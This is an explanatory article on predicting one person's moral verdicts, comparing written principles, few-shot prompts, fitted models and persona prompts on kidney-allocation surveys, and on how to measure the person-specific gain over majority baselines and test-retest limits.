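# Predicting one person's moral judgments: written principles, raw examples and trained models

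## The prediction problem and the ways to solve it

Moral judgment prediction is the task of using information about a person to predict how they would judge a particular case. Suppose Ruth has completed a survey about kidney transplants. The survey showed her 40 pairs of patients who needed a kidney, and for each pair she chose who should get the only one available. She based her choices on each patient's age, number of dependents, and number of alcoholic drinks a week. Each choice is a verdict, one person's moral judgment of one case. A researcher gives 20 of her verdicts to a computer program, the predictor, which then tries to predict the 20 verdicts the researcher has hidden.

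Ruth is invented, but the survey is real. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 40 such pairs, with random values for the three facts, to each member of two groups of 132 people. One group had to pick a patient; the other could also answer "flip a coin". The researchers then randomly split each person's answers into twenty for building a model and twenty for testing it. A program could reproduce the first twenty just by storing them, so its predictions have to be checked against the other twenty, the held-out verdicts, to find out whether it has learned anything that applies to new pairs.

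Most of the methods for this task use a language model, a program that continues text and whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. In pre-training, a computer adjusts the parameters over billions or trillions of words and word fragments so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The model picks up grammar and facts in the process. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) points out that it also picks up statistical regularities that reflect human values and biases. Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. A user then gives the finished model a prompt, the text it responds to, which does not change the parameters.

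### Writing principles from the verdicts

One route turns Ruth's twenty visible verdicts into words. A language model receives the pairs together with her choices and writes principles, general statements in ordinary language meant to explain many of her verdicts at once. Her list might read:

- Prefer a patient with dependents to one without. How many does not matter.
- Ignore small differences in age.
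- If the patients are otherwise level, prefer the one who drinks less.

Real people report rules much like these. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Some considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, some ignored small differences between patients, and some used a feature they felt uneasy about only as a tie-breaker.

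A second model, the executor, then takes the list and a hidden pair and outputs a choice. The executor can also be a simple fixed rule. It never receives the twenty verdicts, so all its information about Ruth comes from the written list, a restriction called a text bottleneck.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) states the task formally, for any collection of choices between two options. Let p_o stand for the original choices, and let p_M(c) stand for the choices that a language model M makes when it follows a list of principles c, the constitution. The problem is to find the constitution that

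maximizes agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n,

where agreement is the percentage of choices that come out identical and n caps the number of principles. The accompanying algorithm has a language model propose candidate principles, groups similar ones, keeps one from each group, tests the survivors against the choices and filters them by the results. The executor M sits inside the formula. A constitution therefore has no score of its own, only a score with a given executor, and "ignore small differences in age" shows why: somebody has to decide what counts as small.

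Ruth can read the list and delete or rewrite a line, and her correction will apply to every later prediction. A program can make such corrections too, and *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model revise a faulty principle. The model receives the comparisons the principle got wrong and some it got right, and must add a condition or exception that fixes the errors and keeps the correct predictions. Ruth might do the same by hand, adding "unless one of them is a teenager" to her line about age.

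The summary can also be free text. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) uses a value profile, a description of a person's values that a language model writes from that person's ratings. The profile passes through the same bottleneck, and Ruth could edit it in much the same way.

### Putting the verdicts in the prompt

A researcher can also skip the summary and paste the twenty verdicts into the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the answers that McElfresh and colleagues had collected. The prompt first describes kidney transplants briefly and states that a patient who doesn't get the kidney will stay on dialysis and probably die within a year. It then instructs the model to act as an assistant that represents a user's values, lists twenty of that user's decisions, and asks for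 a decision on a new pair as if the user were making it.

The prompt contains Ruth's verdicts themselves rather than a summary of them. If she treats teenagers differently from everyone else, and a teenager appears among the twenty pairs, the model has evidence of that. It may not use the evidence, however, and Ruth can't tell by reading the prompt whether it does. She can review her verdicts and correct one she entered by mistake, but she has no statement of what the model inferred from them.

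Ruth could ask the model for its reasons, and it would generate some. Keswani and colleagues distinguish models whose workings a person can follow from explanations that a system generates after the fact, and they cite work that criticizes such explanations as superficial in high-stakes settings. If Ruth objected to an explanation, her objection would change nothing until she added it to the prompt, and she would then be writing a principle.

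### Training a model on the verdicts

Training fits a model's parameters to the verdicts themselves. The model need not be a language model. Each patient in the survey amounts to three numbers, and a small statistical model can work on those directly. McElfresh and colleagues assumed that a person gives each patient a utility, a score for how strong that patient's claim is, which adds up weighted features:

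u = w₁ × age + w₂ × drinks + w₃ × dependents.

In the standard logit model, which they used as a point of comparison, the probability of choosing patient A over patient B depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)).

The computer searches for the weights that make the twenty visible verdicts most probable. Suppose it finds −0.05 for each year of age, −0.5 for each weekly drink and +0.8 for each dependent. In one hidden pair, patient A is 30, with four drinks a week and no dependents, while patient B is 50, with one drink a week and two dependents. The scores are −3.5 for A and −1.4 for B, so P(A) is about 0.11, and the model predicts that Ruth chose B.

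An individual model is a statistical model that learns from one person's verdicts alone. Dickerson and colleagues fitted two other kinds to each respondent: a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the patients (here at most four questions deep), and a small neural network, which passes the features through two layers of simple units. A pooled model learns from many people's verdicts and makes the same prediction for everyone. Language models can also be trained this way. The same researchers fine-tuned four of them on human kidney decisions, aiming to match a population rather than a single respondent.

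How much of a model Ruth can understand depends on its type. The weights above imply that one dependent offsets sixteen years of age, a claim she can understand and may well reject. She can also read a shallow decision tree. The neural network's several hundred weights have no individual meaning, and McElfresh and colleagues concede that their own network does not explain why people are indecisive.

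Readable weights can still misdescribe how she judges. Half of the people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or other non-linear rules, and a single weight per dependent cannot represent a rule that considers only whether a patient has any dependents. Three spreadsheet columns are also enough to describe the kidney patients, but not a story about a family quarrel over a wedding. Somebody would first have to decide which features of the quarrel to record, whereas a language model can take the story as written.

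### Describing the person

The remaining method, a persona prompt, uses none of Ruth's verdicts. It tells a language model to answer as a person with certain traits, demographics or survey answers. For Ruth, it might describe a 52-year-old Methodist nurse from Ohio with two grown children. Ruth would not have to judge twenty cases first, and a survey company may already have the description.

To get from those facts to a choice between two kidney patients, the model relies on what it learned in training about people like Ruth. She can correct the facts, for instance if she has left the church, but she has no control over the inference. She might object to any such inference, because it assigns her the verdict that the model associates with people like her. Dickerson and colleagues raise more practical doubts. Personas require detailed information about the user, they can leave too much unspecified,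 and it is unclear how faithfully a language model follows them.

### Why readable principles matter

The choice between routes depends on more than accuracy, because they also differ in what they offer the person. If Ruth reads a list of principles, she can find an error before it affects a decision, and she can ask whether the list states her reasons or only happens to match her choices. According to Keswani and colleagues, agreement in how a decision is made can matter even more than agreement in the verdict. They cite research in which people expected an AI system to justify its moral decisions to the same extent as a human would.

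Moral philosophy also uses readable principles, in the method of reflective equilibrium. A person begins with considered judgments, which are those she makes when she is informed and calm and has nothing to gain. She looks for principles that account for these judgments and extend them to further cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one of them, and she continues until her principles and judgments agree. In the "wide" version of the method, she also weighs rival principles, arguments and background theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes judgments as expressions of a person's moral outlook and principles as candidate representations of it. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, builds a formal model from the same two parts, an agent's commitments and a theory that tries to systematize them.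 A predictor that outputs only verdicts can give Ruth more judgments to think about, but no principle to test them against.

John Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) sets a demanding standard for how well a list of principles represents moral judgments. Another competent person who applies the principles intelligently and consistently to the same cases must reach the same judgments. The principles must be expressible in ordinary language, and they should be few, because nothing is gained by a separate principle for every case. Rawls also wanted them to cope with new cases, much as a scientific theory has to predict facts not yet known. The executor and the held-out verdicts put only a version of this standard into practice, because Rawls had in mind the shared judgments of many competent judges and excluded hypothetical cases, which would rule out Ruth's survey. He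 also denied that the principles had to be the actual causes of the judgments, so a list could meet his standard and still fall short of what Keswani and colleagues ask for.

Principles that fail on new cases describe the person badly. Ruth might readily endorse "Give the kidney to whoever will benefit most", but if it gets nine of her twenty hidden verdicts wrong, it is not a good account of how she chooses. She may decide that the verdicts were the mistake. Rawls observed that people often blame others for traits they could not have changed, and withdraw the blame when someone reminds them of the rule against it. Four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed an opinion during the conversation. Even without prompting, a person may not give the same answer twice, which is why *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeated some kidney scenarios to the same participants in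 up to ten sessions over two weeks. A held-out test measures how well principles describe the verdicts Ruth gave, but she has to decide for herself whether she ought to live by them.

A person's moral judgments may also not follow any short list of principles. Some philosophers reject the idea that good moral thinking must follow a system of principles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a form of reflective equilibrium that only brings judgments into line with one another. If Ruth's judgments work like that, a predictor with access to her verdicts could succeed where every brief constitution fails. A gap between the routes would be a reason to take this possibility seriously, but not proof, since errors by the model that wrote the principles or the executor that applied them could also explain it.

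### Two questions

Which method best predicts verdicts that the predictor has not seen, and how much of its success comes from the person's data?

The second question arises because many cases are easy. Suppose a hidden pair sets a 25-year-old who never drinks and has two children against an 85-year-old heavy drinker with no children. Most people would probably choose the same way, so a predictor could guess Ruth's choice without knowing anything about her. Its score therefore has to be compared with a majority baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the most common verdict. The predictor should be judged by its person-specific gain, which is its improvement over the best prediction made without any data about her.

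An individual model starts with no knowledge of moral opinion and learns only from Ruth's twenty verdicts. A language model already has what it learned in pre-training, and it can draw on that whether its prompt contains her verdicts, a list of principles or a description of her. Its answers may therefore match hers because of the information about Ruth in its prompt, or because it would have given the same answers for anyone.

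## What a prediction score measures

Suppose a language model that reads Ruth's twenty visible verdicts predicts 16 of the hidden ones correctly, and an executor that reads only her list of principles predicts 15. To interpret these scores, a researcher needs a theory of what information a summary can preserve, and must calculate how many of the hidden verdicts a stranger would guess correctly.

### What a summary can keep

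A model that turns Ruth's verdicts into principles computes one text from another, and a theorem called the data processing inequality limits what any such computation can achieve. Let D stand for her visible verdicts, S for the summary, X for a new case and Y for her verdict on it. If the summary depends on Ruth only through D, then

I(S; Y | X) ≤ I(D; Y | X).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The summary can contain at most as much information about Ruth as the verdicts do, and it usually contains less. The inequality holds even if the model that writes the summary contains a lot of information about people in general, because none of it is about Ruth in particular. Ruth can add information by correcting the summary herself. If she adds an exception for teenagers to a list based on twenty pairs that didn't include a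 teenager, the edited list contains information that the verdicts lacked.

The inequality assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate why this matters with an intercepted, encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power could recover the opponent's plans from it, but any real reader does far better with the decrypted text, even though decryption adds no information. A list of principles can help an executor in the same way. Ruth's twenty verdicts may imply that she ignores the number of dependents once a patient has at least one. A small language model could miss that pattern in the raw pairs and still follow a sentence that states it. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that such derived features make existing information more usable without adding any.

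Xu and colleagues turn this idea into a measurement. They start from a predictive family V, the set of models that the predictor may use. Each model f in the family outputs a probability for every possible verdict. Its log loss on a verdict is −log of the probability it gave to the answer that the person actually chose, so a confident mistake costs a lot. The lowest average loss that the family can reach with the data D is

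H_V(Y | D) = min over f in V of average[−log f[D](Y)],

and usable information is the drop in this loss when the model receives D instead of nothing (∅):

I_V(D → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | D).

A summary can contain more usable information than its source when V excludes some models. If V includes every possible model, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information, and the data processing inequality applies again, which rules this out.

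Predicting a verdict also requires the case, which both models should see. *Conditional probing* (2021) developed a conditional form of the measure for situations like this: both models receive the same baseline information, so only what the extra input adds can lower the loss. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen and colleagues use the case as that shared information:

I_V(D → Y | X) = H_V(Y | ∅, X) − H_V(Y | D, X).

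The subtraction cancels out anything the family can predict from the case alone, including the majority's verdict. To estimate the quantity, Sorensen and colleagues fine-tune two copies of a language model, one with information about each person and one without it, and compare their average losses on people not in the training data.

The same method gives the share of usable information that survives a text bottleneck:

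share preserved = I_V(S → Y | X) / I_V(D → Y | X).

Suppose a model's average loss is 0.60 with no information about the person, 0.50 with her verdicts and 0.53 with a summary of them. The verdicts lower the loss by 0.10 and the summary lowers it by 0.07, so the summary preserves 70% of the improvement. If the summary lowered the loss to 0.48, it would preserve 120%. The model would then be using the summary better than it uses the verdicts, even though the summary may contain less information.

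A share like this applies to one family of models on one dataset, and a stronger model might lower it by extracting more information from the raw verdicts. The estimates also contain error, and Xu and colleagues prove a bound on it. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is larger for more flexible families.

Usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues' definition requires every model family to include models that ignore the extra input. Few-shot prompting lacks this guarantee. Nobody has trained the language model to ignore unhelpful verdicts, so adding them to the prompt may make its predictions worse. The value for a single verdict can be negative even in theory, as *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out. If Ruth's choice in one pair departs from her usual pattern, a model that has learned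 the pattern will do worse on that pair than a model that has no information about her.

### Different principles for the same verdicts

A summary can reproduce every visible verdict and still fail on new ones. Suppose that in each visible pair where dependents seemed to matter to Ruth, the patient with dependents was also the younger one. "Prefer the patient with dependents" and "prefer the younger patient" then explain those choices equally well, but they lead to different choices when a hidden pair has a 60-year-old with two children and a 35-year-old with none. The visible verdicts can't settle which principle is hers, but a model writing her principles has to pick one. It will probably pick the one that sounds more like what people generally believe, in which case majority opinion enters Ruth's list before the executor reads it.

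Boerstler and colleagues measured a version of this problem in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Alongside real participants, they simulated a perfectly consistent one. In their second study, this simulated participant always chose the patient who had waited longer, broke ties by the number of elderly dependents, then by the years of life the patient would gain, and so on through five features. They applied this rule to the pairs that real people had seen, 60 to a session, which is three times the size of Ruth's sample. They then fitted a separate model to each session and found that the models' predictions agreed on only about 89% of all 5.76 million possible pairs. Because one rule had produced all the data, the disagreement came from the limited samples and the fitting.

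However, models with nearly equal accuracy don't always make very different predictions. When Boerstler and colleagues refitted models to each participant's data on 30 random splits, models that were 4 to 6% less accurate than the best one still agreed with it on 90 to 98% of pairs. Rival rules have limited room to differ in a kidney survey with a few numerical features, but they could diverge much more on stories about family quarrels, which have no fixed set of features. In either setting, held-out verdicts can show that a principle is wrong only if they include cases on which the rivals disagree.

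### Subtracting majority opinion

A majority baseline can use the most common verdict in the whole dataset, such as "not wrong", or the most common verdict on each case, which usually accounts for much more of a prediction score. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults and tested the simulations on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Random guessing got 35% of the answers right, and choosing the most common answer to each question got 59.3%. A language model that knew each person's demographics got 60.4%, only 1.1 percentage points more than choosing the most common answer.

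Researchers often don't report how well the average answer to each question would have predicted a person's answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for survey participants. Six compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of those six reported this baseline.

If Ruth is one of five people judging a case, a majority baseline that includes her vote will sometimes match her verdict only because her vote broke a tie. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which analyzes five people's readings of political tweets, avoids this by comparing each vote with the majority of the other four.

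A majority for each case also requires that other people judged the same case. The pairs in Ruth's survey had random values, so few other people, if any, saw the same ones. The majority answer over the whole dataset is a useless baseline there. It scores about 50%, because which patient appears as "A" is arbitrary. A pooled model can replace the majority for each case, because it uses the features of a pair to predict the general opinion, even if nobody has judged that pair.

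Subtracting a pooled model's score removes only as much majority opinion as the model learned. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) reports that a population model, fitted to people's taste ratings without any individual differences, scored lower than a simple majority vote. A gain over that model would partly reflect better prediction of the consensus. The comparison is also unreliable if the pooled and individual models are of different types. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a pooled model made more errors on kidney choices than models fitted to each participant. The pooled model was a fine-tuned language model, GPT-2, while the individual models were neural networks that worked directly on the patients' features, so the difference in errors may come from the model type as well as the personal data.

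The natural control for a language model is its zero-shot prediction, made without examples of the person's judgments. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) used this control in *PERSONAJUDGE*, where they simulated 32 annotators who compared pairs of chatbot responses. Subtracting the zero-shot score removes the effect of the model's default opinion, but the remaining gain can still include impersonal learning, because examples also teach a model about the task. In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 58.5% to 64.2% after it received twenty of a person's decisions. The older Gemini 1.5 Pro had already reached 64.2% without any decisions, and examples did not improve it. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have learned something about each person, or only how people in general allocate kidneys.

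Researchers can also overestimate the value of personal data if they train a model with it and then hide it only at test time. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a system to sort news articles into 15 categories using six articles from each user's history. It scored 79.4% with the right history and 74.5% with the history hidden at test time, an apparent gain of 4.8 points. A system trained without histories from the start scored 77.1%, which reduces the gain to 2.3 points. The rest of the apparent gain arose because the first system had learned to rely on the histories and did worse without them. The task did not involve moral judgment, but the same error is possible with any model trained on a person's verdicts.

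Always predicting a person's most frequent verdict also looks impersonal, but it uses her data. In the news task, each user's most frequent label was right 67.5% of the time, against 47.6% for the most frequent label overall. The same strategy would work well for someone who condemns nearly everything. The gain counts as person-specific, though it requires no knowledge of her principles beyond how severely she judges.

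### Swapping in another person's data

A researcher can test whether a predictor uses Ruth's data at all by replacing the data with someone else's. Ahn and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a language model's answers for 1,728 survey participants. They first removed the general opinion by subtracting the average answer to each question from both the predictions and the real answers. The squared correlation between the remainders was 4.44%. When they matched each participant with the predictions for another participant in the same study, the squared correlation never exceeded 0.036% in 10,000 random reassignments. The predictions therefore contained a weak signal specific to the individual participants.

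The model was still 1.1 to 2.9 points less accurate than the average answer in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, including this one. A predictor can respond to real differences between people and still be less accurate than a baseline that ignores them, for instance because its estimate of the average is wrong. Passing the swap test therefore does not establish a person-specific gain in accuracy.

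Swapping the input is riskier than swapping the output, because two people's histories differ in more than whose they are. When Romanova and colleagues gave their system a random user's articles, accuracy fell by 10.1 points. Most of those articles were about the wrong topics, and six category labels without any text reproduced 86% of the gap between the right user and a random one. With artificial histories assembled from other users' articles, matched to the original in category and similar in wording, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. A random history also left the system 7.9 points below the one trained without histories, so most of the 10.1-point drop was harm from misleading data.

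The advantage of using a user's own history rather than a similar user's was 3.2 points for users in the training data and 0.65 points for new users, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A history may partly help the model identify someone whose habits it has already learned, so a fair test needs new people as well as new cases.

In a small experiment with movie tags, Romanova and colleagues found that accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with none. Most of the improvement therefore came from having any user's history. They ran this version only once, so it is weak evidence, but the same pattern in few-shot prompting would mean that the examples helped the model learn the task rather than the person's views.

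For moral verdicts, a cleaner swap is possible when many people have judged the same cases. The researcher can keep Ruth's twenty cases in the prompt and replace only her verdicts with another participant's. When people have judged different cases, the replacement has to match in content. *Less Is Personal* (2026) builds one of its controls this way, using a record from another user with similar observable content and similar relevance to the query. Even a well-designed swap can understate the value of Ruth's data, because if the other participant happens to think as she does, the score will barely fall even though her verdicts were informative.

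### Scoring the dissents

A baseline that predicts the majority verdict for each case is wrong whenever the person dissents from the majority. Scoring these dissents separately shows whether a predictor ever gets them right. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of models that classify hateful posts, about 70% of predictions on disputed posts matched the majority label, and only 30% matched any annotator in the minority. One model, which had a separate output for each annotator, was the most accurate on posts where everyone agreed but had the widest accuracy gap between agreed and disputed posts. An overall score would have combined the results for both kinds of post.

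A score based only on dissents, the cases where the person disagrees with the majority, can mislead by rewarding predictors that contradict the majority. With two possible verdicts, a predictor that always does so gets every dissent right, and a coin flip gets half of them right on average. The score on dissents is only meaningful alongside the score on the remaining verdicts.

People also dissent at very different rates. Among the five readers of political tweets, the probability of voting against the other four when those four agreed ranged from 1.4% to 16.5%. Frequent dissenters therefore dominate a score that pools all dissents. Scoring each person separately and then averaging the scores avoids this, but the scores for people who seldom dissent are noisy.

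Testing only on cases without a clear majority is another way to keep consensus from contributing to a prediction score. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* restricts one of its tests to pairs of images that the population rates almost equally but the individual does not. On these pairs, models of the individual predicted her preference correctly 56 to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test leaves out cases where a person rejects a strong consensus, which may be the ones that matter most to her.

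### A worked example

Suppose a person gives verdicts on 100 held-out cases, each with two options, and 75 of those verdicts match the majority verdict. Few-shot prompting and a list of principles would then score as follows.

| Predictor | Right on the 75 majority verdicts | Right on the 25 dissents | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline for each case | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Few-shot prompting | 72 | 8 | 80 |
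| Principles | 73 | 4 | 77 |

Comparing accuracy understates what is lost when a model replaces a person's verdicts with a short list of principles. The model gets 77 verdicts right using the principles and 80 using few-shot prompting, so the principles keep 96% of the accuracy. But predicting the majority verdict every time gets 75 right without any data about her. Few-shot prompting improves on that by 5 and the principles by 2, or 40% as much. The principles also find half as many of her dissents from the majority as few-shot prompting does.

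Each method's total combines the cases it gained by departing from the majority and the cases it lost. Few-shot prompting departs from the majority 11 times and is right in 8 of them, while the principles depart 6 times and are right in 4. The two methods are right about as often when they depart (73% and 67%), and the main difference is that the principles do so less often. This could happen because the executor falls back on common opinion whenever the list of principles is vague, or because the list omits half of the person's peculiarities. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

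Results for a single person could also be luck. At an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 4 points with 100 verdicts and about 9 with Ruth's 20 hidden verdicts. A 3-point difference is convincing only when measured across many people. The share of the gain is even less stable than the scores, because it is one small difference divided by another.

### How often people repeat their own verdicts

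No predictor can match answers that a person gives at random. Suppose she has a usual answer to every case and gives it 95% of the time, with independent slips. Two sittings agree when she gives the usual answer both times or slips both times:

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

A predictor that always gives her usual answer matches any one sitting 95% of the time. The best possible score is therefore higher than her agreement with herself across two sittings, which is lowered by slips in both. Park and colleagues compare their best simulation, at 72.8%, with participants' two-week agreement of 79.5%. That agreement is a helpful benchmark, but a good enough predictor could exceed it.

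For verdicts with two options, a researcher can work backward from the agreement r between two sittings to the rate p of usual answers:

p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2.

The formula assumes that every case is equally stable. When stability varies, it gives an upper limit on the average.

Boerstler and colleagues measured the rate of usual answers directly by repeating pairs of kidney patients across sessions. They changed the order of the patients and of their features to disguise the repetition. In the second study, which had 52 usable participants, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, where over 99% of choices went the same way. On three controversial pairs, the rates were 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9%. Someone with a rate of 86% would give the same answer in two sittings only about 76% of the time.

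People varied widely around the average. Their rates on the controversial pairs ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer to a repeated pair. The measure also slightly overstates how consistent unstable people are. Someone who answered ten presentations of a pair by flipping a fair coin would, on average, appear to give their "usual" answer about 62% of the time.

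Carelessness does not seem to explain the slips. On the controversial pairs, people took longer to answer when they departed from their usual choice. They also changed their answers more often when a fitted model gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that these were close calls. Such cases are the hardest to predict and the most informative about how a person weighs one consideration against another.

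In the later study by Keswani and colleagues, 404 people judged the same six kidney pairs, some harder and some easier, over three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. One type of individual model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable, with stability measured both in their answers and in the models fitted to each session. The error rate also tended to be higher the further apart the training and test sessions were. A predictor may therefore match a person's judgments from the time of training better than their later ones.

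In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate the same six actions twice, six to eight days apart, on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The actions came from sacrificial dilemmas, in which an agent can cause one person's death to save five. On average, 14% of people crossed the midpoint between the two ratings, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. If we ignore ratings at the midpoint, the formula above implies a ceiling of about 92% for predicting which side a person takes. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Earlier studies of other moral questionnaires, surveyed in the same paper, found correlations from 0.44 to 0.82.

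People sometimes change a verdict for a reason rather than through a slip. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for such reasoned changes in a third round and found little sign of them. People who had changed a rating were more likely to change it again than people who had not. People who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for only about a sixth of the changes in rating. Unlike slips, though, real changes of mind are something a predictor could keep up with if it were given newer verdicts.

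If the person in the worked example gives her usual answer 95% of the time, the best predictor gets about 95 of the 100 verdicts right, at most 20 more than predicting the majority's answer would. Few-shot prompting achieves a quarter of that gain, and the principles a tenth. Most of her usual answers agree with the majority, so most slips, where she departs from her usual answer, turn an agreement into a dissent. About 4 of her 25 dissents here are slips, and even a perfect model of her usual answers would predict only 21 of the 25. Real slips cluster on close calls, so the most dissents any model could predict is probably lower.

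In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, models of the same person from different sessions gave the same answer on 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. The comparison is rough because the models of different people were trained on all sessions, and so on more data. Still, it suggests that much of a kidney predictor's success with one person would carry over to a stranger.

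### Choosing a metric

Accuracy is the share of verdicts a predictor gets right. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the mix of cases in the test. Adding fifty obvious cases raises every predictor's accuracy and shrinks the differences between them.

Balanced accuracy corrects for one verdict being more common than the other. It is the average of the accuracies for each verdict, such as "wrong" and "not wrong". If someone condemns 10 of 100 actions, always predicting "not wrong" gives an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, because it misses every condemnation. However, a pooled model that predicts the majority's verdict on each action can still have a high balanced accuracy without any data about the person. A researcher can instead average the accuracy on cases where the person agrees with the majority and the accuracy on cases where they dissent. In the worked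 example, the majority baseline then scores 50%, the principles 57% and few-shot prompting 64%.

Log loss also depends on how confident the predictor was. The logit model fitted to Ruth's kidney choices gave patient A a probability of 0.11. If Ruth chose B, the loss (with natural logarithms) is −ln 0.89, or about 0.12. If she chose A, it is −ln 0.11, or about 2.21. Personal data can therefore lower the loss without changing any predicted verdict or the accuracy. For example, raising the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 75% lowers the loss from 0.51 to 0.29. This makes log loss suitable for measuring usable information, but it requires well-calibrated probabilities. Log loss can't be computed for a language model that outputs only a choice, and an overconfident model can have a poor log loss despite good accuracy. A person's inconsistency also limits how low the loss can go. For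 a person who gives her usual answer 95% of the time, even the ideal predictor has an average loss of about 0.20.

Correlation across people measures whether a predictor can tell individuals apart. For each case, the researcher correlates the predictions for many people with those people's actual ratings. A predictor that gives the majority opinion for everyone gets no credit, because its predictions don't vary. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes this measure from correlation across many questions within one person's answers, which can be high for a predictor that captures only which questions get high answers from everybody. In the survey Ahn and colleagues used for their swap test, the model's average answer to each question correlated at 0.77 with the human average, but its predictions captured very little of how individuals differed from that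 average.

Noise limits correlations too. Ahn and colleagues analyzed a survey in which the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They estimated that 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations from the average answer was stable and the rest was noise. The highest squared correlation any predictor could reach is therefore 61.2%. The language model's was 5.28%, about 9% of that maximum. By the same reasoning, the 0.66 correlation between sittings in the sacrificial dilemmas would limit a predictor's correlation with a single sitting to about √0.66, or 0.81.

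A correlation across people may still reflect something crude, such as a general tendency to give high or low ratings. Among the stable differences in the repeated survey, that tendency accounted for 6.4 percentage points of the variance, while people's reactions to particular questions accounted for 54.8. The language model recovered only about a tenth of the variance from those reactions. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so a predictor can rank everyone correctly while predicting judgments that are far too harsh for all of them. And it needs many people's answers to the same case, so it can't be used for surveys like Ruth's, where the pairs were random.

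## Surveys and personas: what models predict without the person's own verdicts

A language model can predict Ruth's verdict on a case without seeing any of her other verdicts. If the prompt contains nothing about her, the model relies on what it learned in training about how people judge such cases. A persona prompt adds facts about her, from a few demographic details to hundreds of survey answers. A method that uses her own verdicts is worth using only if it predicts better than both kinds of prompt.

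### How closely models match average moral opinion

In 2023, Danica Dillion and other psychologists reported that language models closely tracked the average moral ratings that American participants gave to short scenarios. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. Its 727 participants, who matched the US population in ethnicity, gender and age, rated 144 scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Half of the scenarios came from the 2023 study. The rest were altered versions, unlikely to have been in the models' training data, that changed morally relevant facts such as how much harm an act caused or whether the agent intended it.

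The correlation between a model's ratings and the human averages ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. It was a little lower on the new scenarios (0.89 to 0.95) than on the old ones (0.97 to 0.98), but the models' errors were not significantly different in size between the two sets. Memorized answers therefore can't explain much of the agreement.

Models with these correlations can still make sizable errors. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but its mean squared error was 1.00, or a typical error of about one point on the nine-point scale. A smaller model, Qwen-3-32B, had a lower mean squared error of 0.57. When Dillion and colleagues split their human participants into random halves, the averages of the two halves differed by only 0.23 points, so a modest survey still measures average opinion better than a model does.

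Schröder and colleagues had argued in 2025 that the agreement was fragile. They reworded 30 of the 2023 scenarios and found that the models then matched people much less well. However, some of their versions make little sense, such as one in which somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten. Dillion and colleagues found that people rated the reworded scenarios as more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them. When they adjusted for both factors, the increase in model error fell from 1.08 to 0.44 points and was no longer statistically significant. This weakens the case that the models are fragile, but with only 30 pairs of scenarios, it is weak evidence that they are robust.

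Agreement was much lower on questions about family life from a 32-country survey published after both tested models' training data ended. Across 36 questions in each country, GPT-4.1's estimates of the average answer correlated with the real averages at 0.60, and Llama-3.3-70B's at 0.50. The moral scenarios may be easier to rank because they range from kindness to cruelty, while survey questions about working mothers and divorce have averages that are closer together.

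Researchers also can't rely on a model's stated confidence to identify its mistakes. GPT-5 reported lower confidence on scenarios people disagreed about, but its confidence had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how far its rating was from the human average.

### Why a good average says little about one person

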